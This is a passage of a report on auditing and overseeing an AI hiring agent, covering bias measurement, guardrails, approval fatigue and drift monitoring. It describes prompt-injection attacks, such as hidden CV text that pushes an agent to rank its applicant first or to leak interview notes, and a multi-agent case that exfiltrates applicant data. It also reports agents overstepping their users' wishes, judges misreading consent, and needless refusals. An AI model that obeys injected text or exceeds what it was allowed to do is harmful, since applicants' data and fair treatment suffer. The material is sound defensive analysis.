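A more serious objection to paired tests is that they hold schools, employers and career breaks fixed. Real applicants from different groups also differ in these, and most of the unfairness may arise through them. *PopResume* (2026) separates the direct effect of race on a model's score from the indirect effect through the rest of the résumé. For one small model screening software developers, the direct effect was +0.55 and the indirect effect −0.96, for a total of −0.41. A name swap measures roughly the direct effect, so here it would have given the wrong sign for the total effect.

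Paired tests therefore cannot replace real outcomes, but the company can run them before launch, when there are no real outcomes yet, and repeat them when the model or prompt changes. Once the agent is in use, the selection rates of actual applicants should count for more. If those rates show a gap but the paired tests do not, the cause is most likely in the job requirements, the agent's searches or the recruiters' approvals.

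### Missing data and small groups

Calculating selection rates by group requires data on group membership, which many applicants withhold. In the Barcelona audit, 24 per cent of records had no entry for gender. If people who expect discrimination are more likely to leave the question blank, the remaining records may understate discrimination.

The hiring company can ask for the information on a voluntary form and store the answers where the agent cannot read them. Some auditors instead infer a person's group from their name, but wrong guesses shrink the measured gap. Suppose the true selection rates are 50 and 36 per cent, and one in five people labelled as belonging to each group belongs to the other. These errors change the measured rates to 47.2 and 38.8 per cent and raise the ratio from 0.72 to 0.82, which is enough for the agent to pass the four-fifths rule.

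Some groups are too small for a reliable ratio. In Barcelona's data, about 10 of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates reached the shortlist, a rate of 3.5 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for men. A statistical test suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, and Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative. The hiring company could combine several months of data for small groups, or rely more on paired tests, for which it can create as many cases as it needs.

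### Reducing a disparity, and what it costs

The easiest fix is often to remove a requirement that the job does not need. If the document check rejects people for lacking a certificate that few employees use, the company can drop that requirement without changing the model. Measuring each stage separately helps find such requirements.

Adding an instruction not to discriminate also takes little effort, but Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that it may stop working in realistic conditions. Hiding names helps only partly, because models in their tests also favoured candidates whose anonymised résumés mentioned a historically Black college.

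Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal activity. They found the direction in that activity that separated one race or gender from the other, and moved each applicant's value along it to a neutral midpoint. The gaps between groups fell to below 2.5 per cent, and usually below 1 per cent. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model can only ask its supplier to apply it.

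The company could instead set a lower cut-off score for group B until the selection rates match. It would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

Testing can also lead to a second review for some rejected people. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that recalculates a person's score after neutralising signs of sex, age and race. In its worked example, a rejected person's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance. The example uses a standard set of census records rather than job applications, and recalculating an agent's whole run would be harder. A recruiter would still have to read the applications, but the software could help to choose which ones.

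### New York's audit law and the Workday lawsuit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring decisions. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The audits report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and employers must publish a summary. The law does not require ratios by age or an audit of the whole hiring process, so the hiring agent's ranking could pass the audit while the three stages together produced a ratio of 0.73.

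Few employers appear to comply. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 review by Wright and colleagues, which found that only 5 per cent of 391 employers had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96 per cent reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with poor ratios have a reason not to publish them, so this may not mean that the tools are mostly fair. In a 2025 review of 116 public audits, Gerchick and colleagues judged the audits to be incomplete evaluations of bias.

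The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day and that the state comptroller audited the law's enforcement in December 2025. In a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive, though the warning is about the department's work in general.

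A lawsuit may have more influence on vendors. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports Mobley's claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is based in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

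On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made the decisions, and that for most of those who joined the group there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

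According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The hiring company could face the same difficulty if a rejected candidate sued. To answer such a claim, it would need records of whether the agent scored each applicant, which version did so and what the recruiter then decided. It would also need a way to link those records to the separately stored group data.

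## How are an agent's actions checked while it runs?

A guardrail checks an agent while it works, so it can stop a rejection before the candidate reads it. Good records help a company explain a rejection after a candidate has sued.

### Six places to put a check

Suppose a recruiter asks the hiring agent to rank the applicants for vacancy 318 and write to them. One CV contains an instruction in white text to rank that applicant first and email them the other applicants' interview notes. The company can put a guardrail at six points in the run.

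| Point | What the guardrail checks | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Does the request fit the agent's registered purpose? | Allow this one; block a request to leave out anyone over 50 |
| Retrieved text | Does the CV contain hidden text or instructions to the agent? | Change: remove the white text and mark the CV for a recruiter |
| Plan | Do the steps follow the approved procedure? | Ask the recruiter about an unusual step, such as writing to a former employer |
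| Tool call | Do the rules permit this call with these inputs? | Block a search for someone who has not applied; hold a rejection for approval |
| Tool result | Did the database return more than the task needs? | Change: remove sick-leave records before the model reads them |
| Output | Does the summary for the recruiter include claims that the application does not support? | Change the summary or send it back |

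An agent sends an email through a tool call, so the company has to check the email when the agent makes that call. By the time the agent produces its final output, the candidate already has the message.

The tool call is the most valuable place for a guardrail because it is the last moment before something happens outside the model. A guardrail there can block the email with the interview notes, but it can't detect that white text in the CV has moved the applicant up the ranking, because the agent saves the ranking with its usual call and only the order of the names is different. The company has to catch the change when the agent reads the CV, or when a recruiter compares the ranking with the applications.

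An agent can keep running after one of its actions is blocked. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model is told why the action was blocked and instructed to find a safer way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software stops the model and refers the matter to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Without such a limit, an agent could try variations on a blocked action until one got through.

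### Fixed rules in a policy engine

A policy engine can check what the agent does with its access as well as whether it has access. The hiring company's rule for emails might read:

```
when the agent calls send_email(candidate, kind, text):

    address = recruitment_database.address_of(candidate)

    if kind is "acknowledgement" or "missing documents"
       and text matches the approved template:
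           ALLOW, and send to address

    if kind is "invitation" or "rejection":
       if a recruiter has approved this exact text for this candidate:
           ALLOW, and send to address
       otherwise:
           HOLD for the recruiter

    in all other cases: BLOCK
```

The model specifies an email's candidate and text but never its address, so nothing in a CV can redirect the email. The engine compares acknowledgements with a template because the agent could otherwise label a rejection as an acknowledgement. A recruiter's approval applies only to the exact text approved, so the agent can't reword the email afterwards.

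IMDA prefers fixed limits to prompts, especially for higher-risk actions. One reason is that a company can define a rule once and apply it to everyone, whereas prompts vary from user to user. IMDA gives similar advice about procedures. If the hiring agent must check documents before it ranks anyone, the company should build that order into the software rather than instruct the model to follow it.

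IMDA accepts that models do better than rules where a risk is hard to define in advance, such as harmful content. No list of forbidden words would catch every insulting rejection letter, and a rule against the letters "age" would block every email that contains the word "manager".

Fixed limits can be very strict when the task is narrow. In one of IMDA's case studies, the data company Terminal 3 runs a payroll agent. Before each month's run, the head of personnel signs a statement specifying which records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against that statement. The agent works with reference codes instead of names and bank details, so an attacker who hijacks it finds no personal data.

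Rules are much harder to write for an agent that can run any command on a computer. Tencent's coding agent lets developers approve a type of command in advance, such as one that downloads documentation. A later command may begin the same way but also write a file, so the software asks for approval again if the command looks suspicious. Users often write broad rules for convenience. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to allow commands, and most of those rules let the agent run practically anything.

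A rule that checks one call at a time can also miss a harmful pattern across calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticizes the rules in CaMeL, a design described below, for this reason. The hiring agent might have permission for each of 500 searches that together copy most of the personnel database. A limit on searches per hour would help.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score each text, usually between 0 and 1. The company picks a threshold, and the software flags any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

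In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen such detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo, the test environment described earlier, and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. No language model took part, so the tool results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks and replayed the same calls. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks. The table shows figures for four of the detectors, in per cent.

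| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal threshold. For the other three, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1 per cent of harmless text. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result consisting only of "Password updated." A task in AgentDojo involves about 3.5 tool results on average, so a detector that flags 30 per cent of results can stop more than two-thirds of tasks.

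PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent tests, was trained on agent-style text, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. A buyer comparing the two by BIPIA score would choose the wrong one for an agent.

The hiring company should therefore run any detector on its own old CVs and database results before buying it. Harmless files are enough to measure false alarms, and Liu found that detectors' rankings on false alarms carried over fairly well from one agent test to the other. Their rankings on attacks caught did not carry over well, so the company also needs to test detectors with planted attacks. Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, and filters of every kind catch fewer attacks when attackers adapt to them.

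False alarms also affect some people more than others. A security engineer's CV that describes work on prompt injection is more likely to trigger a detector than a chef's CV. If the software silently drops flagged CVs, the company can reject the engineer without anyone deciding to.

### A second model as judge

A language model can also check another model's actions. The company gives it a policy and a proposed call, and it outputs a decision on whether the call should go ahead. It can be used for questions that fixed rules handle badly, such as whether a letter is demeaning or whether the recruiter asked for this action.

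Anthropic's judge for Claude Code skips calls that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and checks riskier calls in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the first stage alone flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless calls, and the full process flagged 0.4 per cent.

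The second stage also cleared some dangerous calls. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The same error could occur at the hiring company if a recruiter wrote "please close vacancy 318" and the agent began sending rejections.

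Anthropic gives the judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and withholds the agent's explanations and all tool results. The agent therefore cannot persuade the judge with its explanations, and text hidden in a document does not reach the judge directly. However, the judge also lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the judge cannot tell whether the number came from a database or the agent made it up.

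Tests of other judges suggest checking single actions is difficult. In *OSGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the actions of agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, and was right 60.2 per cent of the time. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a model trained to check tool calls, which correctly judged 86 per cent of calls in AgentDojo but caught only 53 per cent of the unsafe ones. A buyer who sees only the first figure would overestimate the model, because when most calls are safe, a judge can score well by approving everything.

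*StepGuard* (2026) classified the errors of a similar model. About a quarter of the model's false alarms occurred when the agent had read something suspicious but handled it safely. Its misses had several causes, including harm that emerged only over several steps. If the hiring agent read the interview notes in one call and put them in an email three calls later, a judge that receives only one call would miss this kind of harm too.

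### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

Rules, classifiers and judges all try to recognise a bad action or text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, fixes the agent's steps before any untrusted text arrives. It builds on a two-model design that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the hiring agent, the process would be:

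1. A planning model receives the recruiter's request and the tool descriptions, but no CVs. It writes a short program:

```
for each candidate who applied for vacancy 318:
    cv    = open_application(candidate)
    score = reading_model("Score this CV against the requirements", cv)
    save_score(candidate, score)
    send_email(candidate, "acknowledgement")
```

2. Special software runs the program line by line. It stores each CV under the name `cv`, and the planning model never reads the contents.
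3. A second model reads the CV and returns a score. This model has no tools, so it cannot send an email even if the white text tells it to.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks those labels against the company's rules.

The white text can no longer make the agent email the interview notes, because the program has no such step and a CV cannot add one.

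The labels deal with attackers who cannot add a step to the program but can change the data it uses, such as an email address it has to take from a document. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how labels do this in several systems of this type. Anything that the software derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A combined text may be read only by people who may read every part of it. If recruiters A and B may read the interview notes, while A, B and the applicant may read the CV, then only A and B may read a summary of both, and the software would refuse to email it to the applicant.

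CaMeL limits what the agent does but does not make its judgements trustworthy. The second model still reads the white text and may give the applicant 100 points. This is a serious gap for a hiring agent, because most attackers want a higher place in the ranking.

CaMeL protects agents well on AgentDojo, but they complete far fewer tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL's published figures for GPT-4o with their own tests of other defences. With no defence, 57.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 83.0 per cent of its tasks when it was not under attack. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.6 per cent. Their own defence, a model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result, also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1 per cent. They concluded that AgentDojo's attacks were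 too weak, and built stronger ones. CaMeL's perfect score is the more credible of the two because its protection does not depend on recognising the attack.

Reruns of CaMeL in 2026 found similar protection but a larger loss of useful work. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent finished only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of the protection came from runs in which the agent also failed at the user's task. In 4,706 of these 5,581 runs, the agent made no more than two tool calls, which left little opportunity for an attack to succeed. Both papers present rival defences and tested CaMeL with little tuning, so a careful installation might perform better.

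CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with five models on a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the planner had to commit to a program before any data arrived. For example, the hiring agent could have a Welsh CV translated only if the planner had anticipated one.

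Peters-Gill and colleagues also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, though this may be due more to the age of the attacks than to the model's robustness.

The remaining 0.2 per cent came from text that passed between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked a system of three agents to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction, which the first two agents treated as data. But the coordinating agent then copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though all three agents used CaMeL. In tests, sending data between agents separately from instructions stopped every such attack.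 A fixed rule about recipients would also have blocked this email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes small programs in which information escapes CaMeL's labels, and notes that nobody has proved the design sound. Willison's main worry is that someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and that users will be asked to settle the cases the rules leave open.

### How the mechanisms compare

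Small classifiers are fast, averaging about 20 to 85 milliseconds per check in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026). A judge that reasons before it answers takes longer because it has to generate its reasoning as text. The model in *ToolSafe* produced about 200 to 350 tokens (word fragments) per check, which takes two to three and a half seconds at 100 tokens a second.

| Mechanism | Speed | Main cost | What it covers | How it fails |
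|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Usually a few milliseconds or less | Staff time to write and update rules | Anything the company can define in advance | Misses cases that nobody foresaw; broad exceptions let too much through |
| Trained classifier | Tens of milliseconds | Testing on the company's own data; false alarms | Text that resembles its training examples | Misses unfamiliar attacks; flags ordinary text |
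| Model as judge | Up to several seconds | A model call for each check | Meaning, tone and the user's intentions | Misreads consent; gives different answers to similar cases |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Depends on the number of model calls | Unfinished tasks; rules to write | Actions that untrusted text tries to trigger | Manipulated content still gets through; the plan cannot adapt |

Over the hiring agent's 3,000 tool calls, a classifier that takes 50 milliseconds per call adds two and a half minutes, while a judge that takes three seconds per call adds two and a half hours. If a quick first stage passes only 8.5 per cent of calls to the judge for careful reasoning, the judge's total falls to about 13 minutes.

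Some products combine several mechanisms. The policy engine behind Microsoft's Foundry guardrails applies fixed rules, classifiers and model judgements, according to the company's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (November 2026). For the hiring agent, fixed rules should control email and database access. A classifier can scan CVs, and a model can review the wording of letters, where a mistake is less likely to cause a data breach.

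### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one tool call in 10,000 is harmful. A guardrail catches 95 per cent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. Out of a million calls, 100 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless calls. The share of alarms that are real is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 per cent

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, so anyone who investigates them will soon expect to find nothing. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

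The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are in the material being checked. If one CV in 50 contains a hidden instruction, the same guardrail applied to 5,000 CVs would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 49 of the other 4,900, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. A company therefore gets more from an imperfect detector by running it on documents from strangers than on every database reply.

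False alarms also add up within a run. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent per call, the chance of at least one in a run of 50 harmless calls is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. At the 0.4 per cent that Anthropic measured, it is about 18 per cent. How much this matters depends on what follows an alarm. If the agent tries another way, as Claude Code usually does, it loses a few seconds. If every alarm has to wait for a recruiter, an agent running overnight may spend much of the night waiting.

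### Tests of current products

Independent testing of the guardrails that companies can install is patchy. NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit, lets developers attach checks at most of the points in the table above. It seems to have no independent accuracy figures for agents, and a single figure would mean little because each company using the toolkit chooses which checks to run.

The evidence for Meta's LlamaFirewall is better. Its scanner for injected instructions, Prompt Guard 2, produced few false positives in Liu's tests but missed about 30 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo and 42 per cent of those in τ-bench. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo without attacks. The false positive rate was zero in two of the four settings, 6.7 per cent in another and 15 per cent in the last. LlamaFirewall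 can also run a model that checks the agent's reasoning, which may explain why these rates are higher than Liu's.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a judge that companies can run themselves with their own written policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard with an ordinary OpenAI model of the same size that was only prompted to act as a judge. Across eight sets of test cases, the specialised model averaged 0.82 out of 1 and the ordinary one 0.83. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when given one rule at a time than when given a whole policy. The hiring company should therefore ask separately whether a letter is insulting and whether it mentions someone's health.

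Cloud providers also sell filters. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested two of them on texts about rules for the finance industry. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails wrongly flagged 15.4 per cent of the harmless texts in one set and 10.9 per cent in another. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged none of them, but a filter that never flags anything would get the same result. Both companies may have changed their filters since, and the test covered texts rather than agents' actions.

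### When a person should approve

IMDA advises companies to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and to let users add their own cases. For the hiring agent, rejecting a candidate is high-stakes and irreversible, and searching for someone who has not applied is unusual. A recruiter might also want to approve every message to candidates for a senior post.

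Dayos, the automation company whose risk tiers appeared earlier, shows how this can work with many requests. The table lists its three tiers next to equivalents for the hiring agent.

| Dayos's tier | Share of requests | What its agent does | Equivalent for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60% | Proposes a solution and carries it out if the person who asked agrees | Sends acknowledgements and asks for missing documents |
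| Middle | 30% | Investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve | Drafts invitations and rejections, which a recruiter must approve |
| Highest | 10% | Does not act at all | Has no tool for changing job requirements or personnel records |

Engineers still handle 40 per cent of requests. The access requests in the lowest tier overlap with the permission changes in the highest, so a company that copies the scheme needs to define them more precisely.

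The hiring agent saves less human work than Dayos's agent. Each of its 500 applications ends in an invitation or a rejection, so a recruiter has to approve 500 letters. At two minutes each, that takes almost 17 hours. The company will be tempted to let recruiters go faster, which would make their approval much less useful as a check.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic measured this problem, which NIST calls consent fatigue, with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a programming task with an AI agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's judge blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

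The testers worked in an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most approvals with its own judge. A recruiter who knows the vacancy may well do better than 13.6 per cent. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline over a session, since it was just as artificial at the start.

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents. The approval rate alone proves little, because most single actions are harmless. Some of the gap must also exist because people have more opinions about plans than about individual commands. The gap still supports NIST's idea of a "flight plan" that a recruiter approves once, instead of approving every database search.

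Fixed rules can also reduce the number of approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues had an agent ask for approval only when a call broke a rule about untrusted data. This cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. An agent that knew the rules and planned around them needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier design with similar rules. For example, it could ask the user once to vouch for an email containing ten tasks, instead of asking for ten approvals. A recruiter who vouches for a CV needs to see the extracted text, because white text is invisible on the page.

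IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and clear and state the risk, and that approvers give a written reason for the most serious actions. For example, a recruiter could see a proposed rejection next to the requirement the candidate failed and the relevant lines of the CV. In unclear cases, it may be better to let the recruiter edit the rejection letter than to offer only "approve" and "reject".

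IMDA also advises companies to track how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each. A low overrule rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be right. To test whether the recruiter is checking carefully, the hiring company can copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally add a draft rejection for an invented candidate who clearly meets every requirement. If the recruiter approves it, the company learns that the recruiter missed an obvious error, without harming a real applicant.

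IMDA recommends that the software refuse the action by default when no recruiter is available. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems even when its judge is switched on. People should also review the hiring agent's rejections, and the company can free up time for this by no longer requiring approval for acknowledgements and routine searches.

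## How does anyone notice that an agent has changed?

A guardrail checks the hiring agent's actions one at a time, so it can allow every action while the agent's overall behaviour changes. Suppose the agent starts asking twice as many applicants for missing documents. Each email matches the approved template, so the policy engine allows it. Someone has to compare this month's emails with an earlier month's to notice the change.

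Drift is a change over time in an agent's inputs, behaviour or results compared with an approved earlier record, called the baseline. It can happen slowly, but a supplier's update can also cause it overnight.

### Six causes of drift

| Cause | Example | Best signal |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Graduates apply in autumn, with short CVs and few past jobs | Shares of CVs by length, language, file type and vacancy |
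| A changed right answer | The company stops requiring a degree, but the agent still ranks by it | Recruiters' corrections; graded samples of recent runs |
| A new model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the same general name | A jump in test results on one date; the model name in the trace |
| A changed tool or prompt | The database vendor rewords a tool description | A digest that no longer matches the registry; tool-call counts |
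| Accumulated memory | Notes saved from earlier runs start to influence the ranking | A gap between test results with the live memory and with an empty one |
| Departure from the goal in a long run | While ranking 200 applicants, the agent stops making checks it made on the first 20 | A difference between behaviour early and late in the run |

Engineers call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the right answer "concept drift". Concept drift is harder to detect because the agent does what it did before. If a company drops its degree requirement, the applications look the same and the agent that ranks them makes the same tool calls. It also passes its old tests, because the expected answers follow the old rule. The first sign may be that recruiters keep moving applicants without degrees up the ranking.

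The company can narrow down the cause by running a fixed set of test applications twice each night, once with the agent's live memory and once with an empty one. If both scores fall on the same night, the model, the prompt or a tool has probably changed. If only the live-memory score falls, the agent's saved notes are the likely cause. If neither falls but recruiters make more corrections, the company should check whether new kinds of application are arriving or the right answers have changed.

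### What monitoring collects

Most of the signals come from traces, and a monitoring product can compare traces from different agents only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that software keeps of its own operation, is developing such names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, the number of tokens it used, and the reason the model stopped writing. (A span is the record of one step in a trace.)

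Two of the fields help to detect a new model version. One records the model that the agent requested, and the other records the model that answered. In OpenTelemetry's examples, a request to "gpt-4" gets an answer from "gpt-4-0613". If the second name changes while the first stays the same, the supplier has switched versions.

By default, these traces leave out instructions, messages and tool definitions. Companies have to opt in to recording them, because messages are likely to contain personal data and tool definitions can be very long. A default trace would show that the hiring agent searched the personnel database, but not that the vendor had reworded the search tool's description. The digests in the registry entry would reveal that change without the full text.

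The field names are not final. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August. If an update to the tracing software renamed a field, a chart of the hiring agent's tool calls might fall to zero even though the agent had not changed. OpenTelemetry asks makers of existing tracing software to keep the old names unless a user chooses the new ones, which reduces this risk.

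Some useful measurements come directly from traces:

- Tool calls of each type per run, and how many failed.
- Cost, which the company can calculate from the token counts. A rise may mean that the agent is retrying failed calls.
- Refusals. A new model might decline to summarise applications that mention an illness, and the run would end without an error.

Outcomes and human corrections are usually recorded in other systems. The recruitment database records that a recruiter moved an applicant from twelfth place to third, and someone has to link that record to the right run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want operators to monitor what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. IMDA advises companies to decide first what the logs are for, and to prioritize high-risk actions such as changes to database records.

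### Test tasks on a schedule

The simplest way to find out whether a model has changed is to give it the same tasks again. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in this way, when users could not tell when OpenAI had updated ChatGPT. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a number was prime 84 per cent of the time in March but 51 per cent in June, about as good as guessing. This was partly because the June version less often followed an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5, the older model, got much better at the same task over those months.

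Those models are long out of date, but the study shows that an update can improve one model or ability and damage another, so a company should test models on its own tasks. Comparing two versions also misses any changes that happen between them. *ChatLog* (2023) gave ChatGPT questions from 21 sets of language tests, both monthly and daily, to record smaller changes as well.

A nightly test of the hiring agent might use 40 invented applications, each run five times because the agent's answers vary. The tests can run in the red-team sandbox if the sandbox uses the live agent's current prompt and supplier connection. The company can add new applications but should keep the original 40 so that it can compare new results with earlier ones.

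### When a supplier's own tests missed the problem

Scheduled tests can miss a loss of quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's systems in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, an error in software for Google's chips, sometimes dropped the most probable next word.

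Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

An average can hide such a fault. At first the routing error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. If normal requests fail 10 per cent of the time and misrouted ones 50 per cent, the error raises the overall failure rate from 10 to only 10.3 per cent. To detect that rise reliably, a tester would need about 140,000 runs before the change and as many after it. Some users would have noticed much sooner, because once the system had misrouted one of their requests, it tended to send their next ones to the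 wrong server too. The hiring company should therefore compare results for each recruiter and vacancy as well as the overall average.

The same model can also behave differently depending on which service a company gets it from. After Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, the routing error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service. A trace that records only the model's name would not show this difference.

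Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. In the spring of 2026 it nevertheless had to explain another decline, this time in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning, to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered acceptable. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
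- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion was repeated at every later step, and the agent became forgetful. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

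A similar bug could easily affect the hiring agent, which may wait overnight for a recruiter's approval before continuing. A two-minute test would never trigger it, so some of the nightly tests should include a long pause.

The length instruction is also a reason to question IMDA's suggestion that minor changes, such as prompt refinements, get a lighter review and material changes, such as a new model, get a full one. Lighter reviews save effort, but one sentence in a prompt was enough to make Claude Code perform worse. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to that prompt. For a high-risk agent, the company should run the same range of tests on every prompt change, even if only one person reviews the results.

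Both accounts come from the supplier, so they cover only the problems it found and chose to publish. Users' complaints led to both investigations. A hiring agent lacks this protection, because a rejected applicant doesn't know how the agent ranked anyone else. The company has to rely on its recruiters to notice a strange ranking and should give them a quick way to report it.

### Comparing this month's behaviour with the baseline

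The company can also look for changes in the live agent's traces, without knowing any right answers. A common method is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether today's borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit model. For the hiring agent, it can compare the mix of tool calls:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

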